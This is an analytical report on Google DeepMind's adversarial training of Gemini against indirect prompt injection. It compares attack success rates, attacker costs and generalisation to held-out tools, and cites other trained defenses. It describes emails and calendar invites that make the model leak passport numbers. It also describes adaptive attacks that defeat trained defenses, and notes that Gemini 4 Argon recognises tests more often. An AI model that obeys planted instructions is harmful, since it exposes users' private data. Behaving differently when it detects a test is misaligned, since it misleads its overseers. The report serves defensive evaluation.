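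They also left out the two tools that Google used to make the safe responses. They report no quality score for the Warning and say they didn't study how often the User Instruction Classifier flags harmless actions. A related defense explains prompt injection to the model in the same place as the Warning, after the email. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it lowered the quality score of harmless summaries from 0.29 to as low as 0.12. If the Warning has a similar effect, some of Gemini's training responses were worse than its normal ones, unless the classifier removed them.

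### Does resistance have to cost something?

The idea that adversarial training must make a model less useful comes partly from image classification. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues showed that some tasks force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Suppose a classifier can use one cue that is right 95% of the time and that an attacker can't change, and many faint cues that together are almost always right but that an attacker can reverse. Using the faint cues makes the classifier nearly perfect on ordinary inputs but easy to attack, while ignoring them makes it safer but limits its accuracy to 95%. Shi and colleagues cite this result, along with papers that found small but noticeable losses in language models, and present Gemini as a counterexample to the view that adversarial training always makes a model worse.

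Whether injections force such a trade-off depends on what the user wants. If the user asks for a summary, the model loses nothing by ignoring instructions in the email. Chen and colleagues describe the ideal in *SecPO* as a model that responds to an attacked input exactly as the original model would respond to the clean one:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y\mid \text{attacked input})=\pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid \text{clean input})$$

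Such a model would be completely secure and just as useful as before. But the definition assumes the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and Chen and colleagues exclude cases in which the user wants it to follow instructions in the data. The landlord's notice is close to such a case, because the user wants the model to act on what the notice says. A model that treats every instruction in a document as untrusted is harder to attack but less useful for this task.

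Recent results favor Google's claim when the line between instructions and data is clear. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks for their SecPO model, and Peng and colleagues report that their model stayed within a few percentage points of the original. Training can even help models handle harmless text that looks like an instruction. When asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 19.8% of the time before Meta-SecAlign training and 78.9% afterwards. All of these studies compared the same model before and after the defense, which Google's report doesn't do.

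*Meta-SecAlign* reports results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, which tests a kind of task that LMArena doesn't measure. Without injections, Gemini completed 63.9% of the tasks, compared with 79.4% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. With injections, the figures fell to 52.6% for Gemini and 67.4% for GPT-4o. The two models differ in far more than their security training, so the gap can't be attributed to it. Without scores for a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash trained without the injection examples, outsiders can't tell whether the security training lowered its performance, raised it or made no difference.

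## How far did attack success fall between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5?

Attack success fell in all six adaptive tests that Google reported for both generations, by 5 to 99 percentage points. Against Gemini 2.5, attacks using the most successful search method still extracted a passport number more than half the time by email and nearly every time through a calendar invite.

### The test

Shi and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no adversarial fine-tuning, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did. They tested the models without the classifiers and confirmation steps that Google uses in its products, so the results measure only the models' own resistance to attacks. The risk to someone using Gemini in Gmail should be lower than these results suggest.

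In both scenarios the user asks for a summary, and the attacker wants a passport number from earlier in the conversation. The attack requires Gemini to email the number in one scenario and, in the other, to write it into a shared calendar event with a tool that Google had held out of the adversarial training data.

TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search each searched for new triggers against each model. For Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues tested each method's triggers, fewer than 20 per scenario, on 500 conversations that the search hadn't used, and reported the attack success rate (ASR) of the best one. *Gemini 2.5* also reports using 500 conversations for its email tests. The calendar tests probably used 500 too, since their results are all multiples of 0.2%. An ASR of 53.6% then means that the same trigger worked in 268 of 500 conversations.

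| Scenario | Search method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 | 46% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 25.4 | 38% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 70.6 | 94% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 | 5% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 37.2 | 38% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 98.6 | 100% |
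| Mean of the six | | 89.4% | 42.1% | 47.2 | 53% |

### What "approximately 47%" means

Shi and colleagues report a reduction of "approximately 47%" in attack success rate (ASR). This matches the fall in the mean ASR, which was 47.2 percentage points before rounding. But a 47% reduction would normally mean that 47 of every 100 attacks that used to succeed now fail. By that measure the reduction was 53%, so their figure slightly understates the improvement.

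Averaging is a bigger problem. A mean over three methods is the success rate of an attacker who chooses one at random, and Beam Search accounts for 60% of the total fall. Excluding Beam Search, the mean ASR fell 29 points, from 91% to 62%.

The mean also hides a difference between the scenarios. Averaged over the three methods, ASR fell by 47 points in both the email and calendar scenarios, but in the calendar scenario 70% of that fall came from Beam Search, and the most successful attack hardly weakened.

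A real attacker would use the most effective attack, which was TAP in both scenarios and against both models, so TAP's success rates matter most for security. They fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5 in the email scenario, and from 100% to 94.6% in the calendar scenario. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Unveils Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* cited the email figures as its example of what the training had achieved and omitted the calendar figures.

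Gemini 2.5 was still vulnerable in the calendar scenario, where TAP found a trigger that worked in 473 of 500 conversations. The 0% for Beam Search therefore means only that it failed to find such a trigger. Training may have made the attacker's call so improbable that adding random tokens never raises its probability enough to matter, even though a well-told story would still fool the model. This is a guess, but it fits Shi and colleagues' suspicion that some defenses deprive a search of useful signal without removing the weakness.

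*Gemini 2.5* reports that Beam Search was still the most effective of the three methods against the larger 2.5 Pro model in the email scenario, succeeding 63.8% of the time. TAP succeeded 30.8% of the time. The Flash results are therefore not a reliable guide to which attacks the training dealt with in Pro.

### An attacker can send more than one email

The results for the best trigger describe an attacker who sends each person one text. Suppose the attacker has several, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if trigger $j$ works in conversation $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Google's measure is on the left of this inequality, and the share of conversations in which at least one trigger works is on the right:

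$$\max_j\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{ij}\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j A_{ij}$$

If one trigger works in only half of the conversations and a second works only in the other half, the left side is 50% and the right side is 100%.

Repeated attempts matter much more for Gemini 2.5 than for Gemini 2.0, where a single email already succeeded almost every time. Suppose an attacker sends someone the best email trigger from each of the three methods, and Gemini summarizes each in turn. Given only the published rates, the chance that at least one works against Gemini 2.5 is between 53.6% and 98.6%. It would be 74% if the three succeeded or failed independently, but it is probably lower, because a trigger is likely to work in the same conversations as the others. Even so, the improvement in the email scenario would be smaller against a persistent attacker than the fall from 99.8% to 53.6% suggests.

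### Did the attacks become more expensive?

Google DeepMind wants attacks to be more expensive as well as less successful. Shi and colleagues counted the queries each search sent to the model, and TAP needed no more to find its best trigger against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0.

A strong trigger against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost under $10. A query to Gemini 2.5 may cost more or less, but nothing in the query counts suggests that a TAP search became expensive. The attacker now gets a weaker trigger for the money, at least in attacks by email.

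The attacker also pays for the search only once, because the same trigger can be sent to any number of people. Suppose a search costs $10 against either model, and 1,000 users ask Gemini to summarize the resulting email. At the measured rates, the attacker would get 998 passport numbers from Gemini 2.0 and 536 from Gemini 2.5. The search cost per stolen number would rise from one cent to just under two. In the calendar scenario, it would stay at about one cent.

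Training can raise the cost of an attack by much more than this. In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues attacked the open model Qwen3.6-27B before and after adversarial training, allowing up to 800 attempts at each of 80 test cases. Their attack, which evolves its triggers over many rounds, succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the untrained model, at an average cost of $0.88 per success. After SecPO training, it succeeded in 8.8% of cases, at an average of $34.90 per success. These averages exclude spending on cases where the attack failed, so they understate the attacker's total spending.

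A version of Qwen with the earlier Meta-SecAlign training had an ASR of 78.8%, hardly better than the untrained model, but a successful attack on it cost $5.92, almost seven times as much. The TAP result for email is closer to the opposite, since the success rate nearly halved but the number of queries didn't rise. But Chen and colleagues searched for a separate attack on each test case, so their costs aren't comparable with the price of one of Google's reusable triggers.

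### How precise are the numbers?

With 500 conversations, the margin of error at the 95% confidence level is about 4.4 percentage points either way for an ASR near 50%, and about two points for an ASR of 94.6%. Even the smallest fall in the table, from 500 successes to 473, is too large to be explained by the choice of conversations. The 0% ASR for Beam Search is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

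These margins apply to one trigger. They leave out the luck of the search, since another run of the same method would produce different triggers. There is some evidence of how much results can vary, because *Gemini 2.5* contains a second set of email results for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Search method | ASR in Shi and colleagues | ASR in *Gemini 2.5* |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 68.0% |
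| Beam Search | 74.8% | 67.2% |

The two Beam Search results differ by 7.6 points, more than a different sample of 500 conversations would usually produce. Google may have run a new search or tested a slightly different version of the model. Using the second set of results instead of the first only changes the mean fall in the email scenario from 47 points to 45. But a difference of a few points between two searches is weak evidence that one model is safer than another.

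Reporting only the best trigger inflates the results slightly, because Shi and colleagues picked it using the same conversations they scored it on, so some of its lead will be luck. If 19 triggers all had a true success rate of 50%, and the chance errors in their scores were independent, the best would score about 54% on average. The effect should be smaller in practice, since triggers differ in quality and are tested on the same conversations. It also differs between the two models, because luck can't have added much to a measured ASR of 99.8% but might have added a few points to one of 53.6%. If anything, this bias makes the improvement in the email scenario look smaller than it was.

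The strength of the search adds much more uncertainty, in the other direction. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind later measured its effect on newer models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and seeing one another's best attempts. The agents tried to make the target call an unrelated and usually harmless tool, so the results aren't comparable with the passport tests.

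When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, the attack succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within the full budget of at most 320. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, the attack almost never succeeded within 150 queries. Someone who ran only the weaker attack would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was nearly immune. The 53.6% for Gemini 2.5 likewise depends on the TAP search that produced it, and a stronger attacker could well have succeeded more often.

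### Did the adversarial training cause the fall?

*Gemini 2.5* states that the new models' greater resilience "is a result of the security adversarial training". Google's published results can't establish this, because they compare two different models. To isolate the effect, Google would have had to train a second Gemini 2.5 Flash the same way but without the injection examples, and run new searches against both. Neither report gives results for such a model.

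Gemini also changed in other ways between the generations. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests, and Google worked on making their successors more helpful and better at following instructions. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score for helpfulness and instruction following was 13.2% lower for 2.0 Flash and 13.6% higher for 2.5 Flash. A model that follows instructions more readily might also follow the attacker's, or it might stick more closely to the user's. Adversarial fine-tuning could therefore have reduced attack success by less than the table suggests, or by more if the other changes made Gemini easier to attack.

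The change from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 gives some idea of how much attack success rate (ASR) can vary without adversarial training. In the email scenario, ASR fell by 28.2 points for Actor-Critic and 17.2 for Beam Search from 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, but rose by 16.2 for TAP. From 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, by the same report's figures, ASR fell by 27.2 points for Actor-Critic, 63.0 for Beam Search and 44.8 for TAP.

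Actor-Critic's success rate therefore fell about as much in a generation without adversarial training as in the generation with it, so its fall is poor evidence that the training worked. The success rates of Beam Search and TAP fell by much more than they had changed in the earlier generation, when TAP's rose. It seems likely that the training caused a good part of these two falls, although there is only one earlier change to compare each with.

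Results within the 2.0 generation are a reason for caution even about TAP. Its ASR against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller model without the adversarial training, was 64.8%, only 11 points above its ASR against 2.5 Flash. Google attributes this to Flash-Lite's lower capability, which implies that two models can differ widely in ASR for reasons other than training against injections.

Other researchers have compared defended and undefended versions of the same model, which is the comparison missing here. Chen and colleagues started from the same Qwen model each time, so a change of generation doesn't contribute to the gap between 81.3% and 8.8%. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a similar comparison between an undefended model and versions of it trained with two different defenses. The researchers used reinforcement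 learning to train an attacker against each version and measured how often it succeeded.

Repeating that for a model of Gemini's size would take a lot of compute if all of training had to be run twice. It would take less to start from a checkpoint saved late in training and finish training it both with and without the injection examples. Without published results of that kind, the fall in the table is best described as the difference between two Gemini models, one of which had adversarial training.

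### Adding the Warning defense

Shi and colleagues also tested the trained model together with the Warning defense, which tells Gemini not to expose private information. They used the calendar scenario and TAP, the combination in which Gemini 2.5 had done worst:

| ASR of TAP, calendar scenario | Without the Warning | With the Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

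Attack success rate (ASR) fell by 5.4 points from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 without the Warning, and by 4.6 points with it. Adding the Warning lowered ASR far more, by 89.2 points on Gemini 2.0 and 88.4 points on Gemini 2.5.

In relative terms, the newer model appears to help more once the Warning is in place. With the Warning, the attack succeeded in 54 of 500 conversations (10.8%) on Gemini 2.0 and 31 of 500 (6.2%) on Gemini 2.5, a reduction of 43%. If the two protections worked independently, the expected ASR for the combination would be 94.6% of 10.8%, or 10.2%. The measured rate is lower, so adversarial training may help Gemini act on the Warning. But the gap between 10.8% and 6.2% is smaller than the gap between Google's two Beam Search results for the same email test, and a luckier search could have closed it. The newer model might also be better at following the Warning for reasons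 unrelated to adversarial training.

In the calendar scenario, the ASR was 94.6% for Gemini 2.5 without the Warning, but 10.8% for Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial fine-tuning, with that one sentence added to its prompt. The gap is odd because Gemini 2.5 was trained on responses to prompts that contained the Warning. If it had fully learned to behave as though the Warning were always there, it should have done about as well without it as Gemini 2.0 did with it.

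Shi and colleagues consider adversarial training necessary but not sufficient, and they recommend combining it with defenses outside the model. They expect the combination to push attackers toward methods that take more resources or are easier to detect. The 94.6% is ample evidence that training alone wasn't sufficient. The table gives less support for calling it necessary, because a developer who could have only one of the two protections would choose the Warning.

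That choice might be a mistake outside the test. Shi and colleagues caution that the Warning may be overfitted to this simple setting, in which the attacker always wants private information and the user never needs Gemini to share any. Because the Warning forbids sharing private information, it could block legitimate sharing in other settings, and it wouldn't forbid an attack that doesn't seek private data.

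## Does the protection extend to tools and attacks outside the training data?

Google tested Gemini 2.5 on conversations and tools that weren't in its adversarial training data, and at least some of the protection carried over. Google didn't test whether the model also resists attack methods missing from that data. In tests on other models, researchers found that new attacks beat some trained defenses almost every time, but beat one defense only about one time in ten.

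New conversations, tools and attack methods need separate tests because a model can generalize to one and not another. Gemini might learn to ignore a malicious email whichever passport number it targets, but still obey the same text in a calendar invite. Or it might ignore that text in every tool, but obey it when an attacker words it differently.

### New conversations

Shi and colleagues kept the test conversations, and the private values in them, out of the training set, so Gemini 2.5 couldn't pass the tests by memorizing particular chats or passport numbers. Every attack success rate (ASR) they report for it comes from these test conversations. Any resistance they measured therefore extends to new conversations. They don't report the ASR on the training conversations, which would show whether the model is less resistant in new ones.

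The researchers used different private data values for training and testing, but they don't mention using different types of data. Gemini probably trained on attacks that sought passport numbers and then faced attacks that sought different passport numbers. The tests can't show whether it would protect a kind of secret that never appeared in training, such as a medical diagnosis.

### Email and calendar

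Shi and colleagues also divided the tools that attackers exploit by whether they appeared in the training set. Gemini 2.5 could use both the email function and the calendar event function, but its adversarial training included only attacks that exploit the email function.

The separation may be less strict than it sounds, because Shi and colleagues also list calendar access among the tools in the conversations they created for training. They may have trained Gemini on attacks that involved another calendar function, in which case the test tool wasn't entirely unfamiliar. Or the list may describe the conversations before they divided them into training and test sets.

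The protection appears to have extended to the held-out tool, the calendar, against two of the three search methods, but much less against TAP. From Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5, TAP's success rate fell by 46.2 percentage points for email but only 5.4 for the calendar. The other two methods' success rates fell more for the calendar than for email, so the mean ASR of all three fell by similar amounts, 47.4 points for email and 47.1 for the calendar.

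The three methods' mean ASR against Gemini 2.0 also differed, at 80% for email and 98% for the calendar, so the calendar rate could fall further. Relative to those starting rates, ASR fell by 59% for email and 48% for the calendar.

The TAP result may mean that Gemini learned to resist well-written stories in emails but not in calendar events, though the calendar attack may also have been easier from the start. Against Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial fine-tuning for either attack, Actor-Critic and Beam Search both did much better with the calendar than with email. The email attack requires Gemini to send a message to a stranger, while the calendar attack only requires it to edit the event the user has just asked about, which may look less suspicious.

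TAP succeeded almost every time against Gemini 2.0 with both tools, so its success rates there can't show which attack was easier. The odds of success, meaning the number of conversations in which a trigger works for each one in which it fails, give an idea of how much this could matter. For email, they fell from 499 to about 1.16:

$$\frac{499}{1}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{268}{232}\approx 1.16$$

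That is a reduction in the odds by a factor of about 430. For the calendar, the attack's odds of success against Gemini 2.5 were 473 to 27, or about 17.5 to 1. If they had also fallen by a factor of 430, they would have started at about 7,500 to 1, or roughly one failure in 7,500 conversations. A test on 500 conversations would then show a 100% success rate, as Google measured, about 94% of the time.

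The factor of 430 is very imprecise because it depends on a single failed conversation. A fall of 5.4 points is compatible with equally good protection for both tools, but also with much worse protection for the calendar.

Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater capability limited the fall in success rate for attacks written in natural language, especially TAP. That doesn't explain the gap between the tools, because the same model handled both.

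Comparing one tool that the training covered with one that it didn't can't separate the effect of the training from differences between the tools. Google could separate them by training one version of Gemini on email attacks and another on calendar attacks, then attacking both versions through both tools. If it matters which tool the training covers, each version should better resist attacks through the tool it was trained on. Testing many tools of each kind would also help. Shi and colleagues write that email and calendar are two of many functions in their wider evaluation and that the results for these two are representative, so Google presumably has some of this data.

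### Five held-out tools and old triggers

Google published one result that covers more tools. Before running new searches against Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues tested it on 1,799 prompts containing triggers optimized against Gemini 2.0. The prompts covered all three types of private data and five tools that weren't in the adversarial training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

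This apparently strong evidence that the protection extends to new tools comes from static attacks. When Google ran its searches again on the new model, TAP found the calendar trigger with the 94.6% success rate. Shi and colleagues write that if they had stopped at the static attacks, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

The two results aren't directly comparable because the 18% is an average over a large set of prompts, while the 94.6% is the success rate of the best trigger from one search. Some triggers in the static set may have worked far more often than 18% of the time, and an attacker who tests several triggers before sending one would pick those. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk from such an attacker.

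The fall from 92% to 18% probably also overstates what the training did. Triggers optimized against Gemini 2.0 exploit its particular weaknesses, and some would fail on almost any other model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. They ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, then replayed 2,679 attacks that had each worked against at least one model against all of them. Only 53% succeeded even on the most vulnerable model, and 2.5% succeeded on the most resistant. Some of these failures are due to chance, because an attack that works once doesn't always work again on the same model.

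The static test still shows that an attacker who copies an old trigger and sends it without testing it will usually fail against Gemini 2.5, even through a tool that its adversarial training didn't cover. But Shi and colleagues don't break the 18% down by tool, so it could be an average of four well-protected tools and one badly protected one. They also give no static result for the trained tools, so we can't tell whether those did better.

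### New attack methods

Google tested the finished model with new triggers, but it generated them with TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, the same methods it had used to produce seeds for the training attacks. Shi and colleagues write that adversarial training protects against known attacks, but acknowledge that any protection against unknown ones is "unquantifiable."

Google can't test Gemini against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it could have estimated the effect of a new method by leaving a known one out of training. For example, it could have trained Gemini on attacks from TAP and Beam Search and tested it with Actor-Critic. The result wouldn't show how Gemini would do against every future attack, but it would show whether resistance to some methods carries over to another at all.

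The protection may not always extend to unfamiliar tools and attacks. Li and colleagues argue that supervised training against attacks can teach a model shortcuts based on surface features. A shortcut keeps working as long as new attacks share the feature it depends on, and attacks from the same three methods are more likely to share it than attacks from a different source. Good results against familiar methods therefore don't show whether a model has learned to ignore planted instructions or only to recognize what TAP's triggers tend to look like.

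Other research teams have tested this kind of generalization or limited their claims because they hadn't. *TRACER* (2026), a study of another training defense, tested newly worded attacks from the same families as the training attacks, so it claims robustness only to "known or family-matched attacks." The same description would fit Google's results.

*ToolHazard* (2026) trained a model on three attack strategies and tested it on three others. The attack success rate fell from 37.2% to 26.9%, so some protection carried over, but most of the attacks that had worked before still did. Training on all six strategies gave a similar result, so the improvement wasn't modest mainly because the strategies were unfamiliar. The strategies were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted them to the trained model might have succeeded more often.

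Google invited independent groups to test an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for indirect prompt injection using their own methods, according to the *Gemini 2.5* report. The groups looked for weaknesses in the model's function calls and for subject areas where attacks worked more often. Google published no success rates from these tests, and it hadn't arranged any external safety testing of the Flash models by the time of that report.

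### How trained defenses have fared against stronger attackers

Defenses that rely on training have a poor record once attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections using adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the 12 involved training a model on attacks, and all three failed. Meta-SecAlign, for instance, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a static test of tool use, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%.

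The paper, which shares seven authors with Google's Gemini report, concludes that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize, as researchers had already found with image classifiers. It argues that only training that keeps optimizing attacks against the current model has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Google appears to have prepared its triggers in advance, so the same limit may apply to Gemini.

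Gemini's adversarial training wasn't among the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, but they used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model when they tested Model Armor, a Google filter. Their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Success required getting past the filter and making Gemini carry out the injected task, so Gemini's own training evidently didn't stop the attack. Without a comparison to Gemini without adversarial training, the result doesn't show whether the training made the attack any harder.

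Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worst of the 13 models in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. Attacks on it succeeded in 8.5% of attempts, and at least one worked in each of the 37 scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which did best, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and in 13 of the 37 scenarios. The 8.5% is lower than Google's own figures, but it counts every attempt, including early experiments, while Google reports only the best trigger. Participants also had to conceal the attack from the user, but unlike Google's attacker, they could see the conversation in advance.

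The competition also provides limited evidence about unfamiliar tools. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated software through screenshots, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary tool calls. Google's report deals mostly with text, so the adversarial fine-tuning may have prepared Gemini less well for screenshots. But the scenarios also differed in other ways, and the competition again had no Gemini without that fine-tuning for comparison.

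The best evidence that training can generalize comes from *SecPO*. Chen and colleagues trained the open model Llama 3.1 8B on attacks that a single search method generated during training, then tested it with three methods that weren't used in training, including TAP. The mean ASR was 10.5%, compared with 89.6% for the same model with Meta-SecAlign's training. TAP succeeded in 12.2% of cases, even with up to 800 attempts at each. These rates can't be compared with Gemini's because the injected tasks didn't involve stealing private data. Unlike Google's methods, however, these were new to the model.

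Their experiment with a fixed set of attacks is closer to what Google seems to have done. After training on the attacks made against Llama, the larger Qwen3.6-27B had a mean ASR of 9.2% against the same three methods, compared with 92.6% after Meta-SecAlign's training. Training on a fixed set of attacks made against another model can therefore produce a defense that holds against new methods, which is more encouraging for Google than Nasr and colleagues' conclusion.

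But the result also depended on the training objective. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on the same attacks with Meta-SecAlign's objective, one of the three attack methods still succeeded 60.9% of the time. With SecPO's objective, which pulls the model toward the responses it would give without the injection, that fell to 13.3%. Google trained Gemini with a third objective, so even if its thousands of successful triggers were strong enough to teach a general defense, Gemini may not have learned one.

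SecPO's protection also extended to tools, although its training examples contained no tool use. On 1,838 simulated tasks for AI agents, a fixed set of injections succeeded 7.6% of the time against the trained Qwen and 50.8% against the original. The defense also worked against instructions placed in images, though SecPO's training used only text. In three such tests, adaptive attacks succeeded between 80% and 100% of the time against the original model and never against the trained one.

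A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues put all untrusted text in a separately labeled part of the prompt and trained the model to ignore any instruction there. That rule isn't specific to email or calendars, so it should apply to any tool whose output carries the label. Gemini's prompts also label tool output, so if Gemini had fully learned such a rule, it should have protected the calendar about as well as email. The TAP result gives little reason to believe Gemini did learn it fully, though it doesn't rule that out, because the calendar attack may have been easier.

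Chen and colleagues tested SecPO only on open models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and they warn that stronger attacks may defeat it. Meta-SecAlign had also looked secure in its developers' tests, until Nasr and colleagues attacked it. SecPO came out in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to attack it.

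## What is known about Gemini versions after the first 2.5 models?

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, which came out soon after its May 2025 results, appears to contain the last attack success rates (ASRs) directly comparable with those results. Google then mostly claimed improvement without giving figures until October 2026, when it reported ASRs of 0.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and 0% for Gemini 4 Carbon on a different test. When Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had teams of AI agents attack Argon, the agents succeeded in 34% of scenarios.

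### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Shi and colleagues compared Flash models, and the technical report added the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google used the same email scenario and again reported results for the best trigger from each search method, tested on 500 conversations. The three results for 2.5 Flash are identical to Shi and colleagues', so Google probably reused them instead of running new searches.

Google also listed each model's change from its Gemini 1.5 predecessor, which is enough to work out the older ASRs:

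| Search method | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 82.2% | 64.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |
| Actor-Critic | 96.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 75.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| Mean | 87.6% | 64.1% | 77.9% | 32.9% | 95.1% | 52.0% |
| Most successful | 96.2% | 75.4% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 99.4% | 63.8% |

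From 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro, the mean ASR fell by 43 percentage points, and the ASR of the most successful attack fell by 36. It is even harder to say how much of this came from adversarial fine-tuning than it was for Flash, because the comparison skips a generation. The table has no column for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released only as an experimental model, according to Google DeepMind's list of model documentation, *Model cards*. Flash's mean ASR had already fallen by about 10 points between 1.5 and 2.0, before Google introduced the training, and Pro's may have fallen then too.

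The best attack on 2.5 Pro, a Beam Search trigger, stole the passport number in 319 of 500 conversations. A filter that flags unnatural text would protect Pro's users very little. It should catch many Beam Search triggers, which end in unrelated word fragments, but Actor-Critic triggers are in readable prose, and the best of them worked in 307 conversations.

Google wrote in the technical report that it was still developing its adversarial training techniques, so it evidently intended to keep using them after Gemini 2.5.

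### Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.8

Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* in November 2025. It lists prompt injection among the risks that Google has mitigated but gives no success rate, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. In the card, Google attributes part of the model's better performance to changes in its architecture. The effects of fine-tuning an older model don't automatically carry over to one with a new architecture, so Google would have had to train Gemini 3 against injections again. The May 2025 results can't show how well any such training worked.

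Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for details of the model's training data. This makes it hard to tell whether Google changed its training against injections between the two versions.

The clearest confirmation that the training continued is an April 2026 post by Google about its Workspace products. Google says it uses synthetic data and new attack patterns to make Gemini better at ignoring embedded commands. It claims that Gemini has become "significantly more adept" at this and that attacks now succeed less often, with no loss of efficiency in routine work. Google doesn't give a success rate or specify which versions of Gemini it is comparing.

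The post also describes a test that could produce such figures. Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps with a defense on and then off, and compares the results. This works well for a classifier, which Google can remove without changing anything else. But Google can't switch off what Gemini learned in training, so measuring the effect of that training would require a second Gemini trained without the injection examples.

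Google then released new Flash models quickly. Its list of model cards has entries for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, 3.6 in July, 3.7 in August and 3.8 at the start of September. Google later compared Gemini 4 Argon with 3.8 Flash and reported that Argon did significantly better on all its prompt injection tests. This comparison doesn't show whether 3.8 Flash was more or less resistant than 2.5 Flash.

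### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to paying subscribers and developers in mid-October 2026, after about two weeks of access for selected partners only. Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In Google's tests, Argon followed instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails in 0.7% of cases, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report from Punto Informatico.

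Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports the same figure for Argon's ASR on the Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Carbon, a later model designed for software engineering and cybersecurity, resisted every attack in the benchmark.

Neither article gives the number of attacks, so the difference between 0.7% and 0% is hard to interpret. If Gray Swan used only 134 attacks, a single success would account for Argon's 0.7%, and Carbon's true ASR could still be as high as 2.2%. If it used 10,000, about 70 attacks succeeded against Argon, and Carbon's true ASR is very probably below 0.03%.

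Both figures are much lower than the 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they measure something different. Google's 2025 figures give the success rate of the best trigger a search found. The 0.7% is an overall rate, which can be low even if a few attacks nearly always work. Whether anyone adapted the attacks to Argon also matters. If the benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, it is a static test, and Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that relying on static tests gives a false sense of security.

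Kurakin and colleagues adapted their attacks to Argon, and their 34% success rate shows that a determined attacker can get Argon to follow planted instructions far more often than the benchmark result suggests. The figure isn't an estimate of how often Argon would leak private data, because Argon might refuse to reveal a passport number more often than it refuses the mostly harmless tool calls in their test.

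Google's own documents also suggest that Argon may have done less well on some tests. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the 14-page model card and 217-page safety report and called the model's resistance to prompt injection "world class." In the summary quoted in that review, Google claims only that Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios." Google would be unlikely to describe a failure rate of 0.7% that way, so the phrase probably covers harder tests as well.

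The review also criticizes the safety report as a whole, saying that many scores came without enough explanation to tell what they meant and that Google switched between 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro as the comparison model so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest example concerned flattery of the user, not prompt injection, but it is still a reason not to put much weight on a claim that Argon beats one particular older model.

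Argon's test results are also harder to interpret because it recognizes tests much more often than earlier models did, though thezvi found mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. Injection tests usually use invented inboxes and users. A model that notices this might be more suspicious of a strange email than it would be in a real inbox, which would make the measured ASR too low. It is unknown whether this happened in Argon's injection tests.

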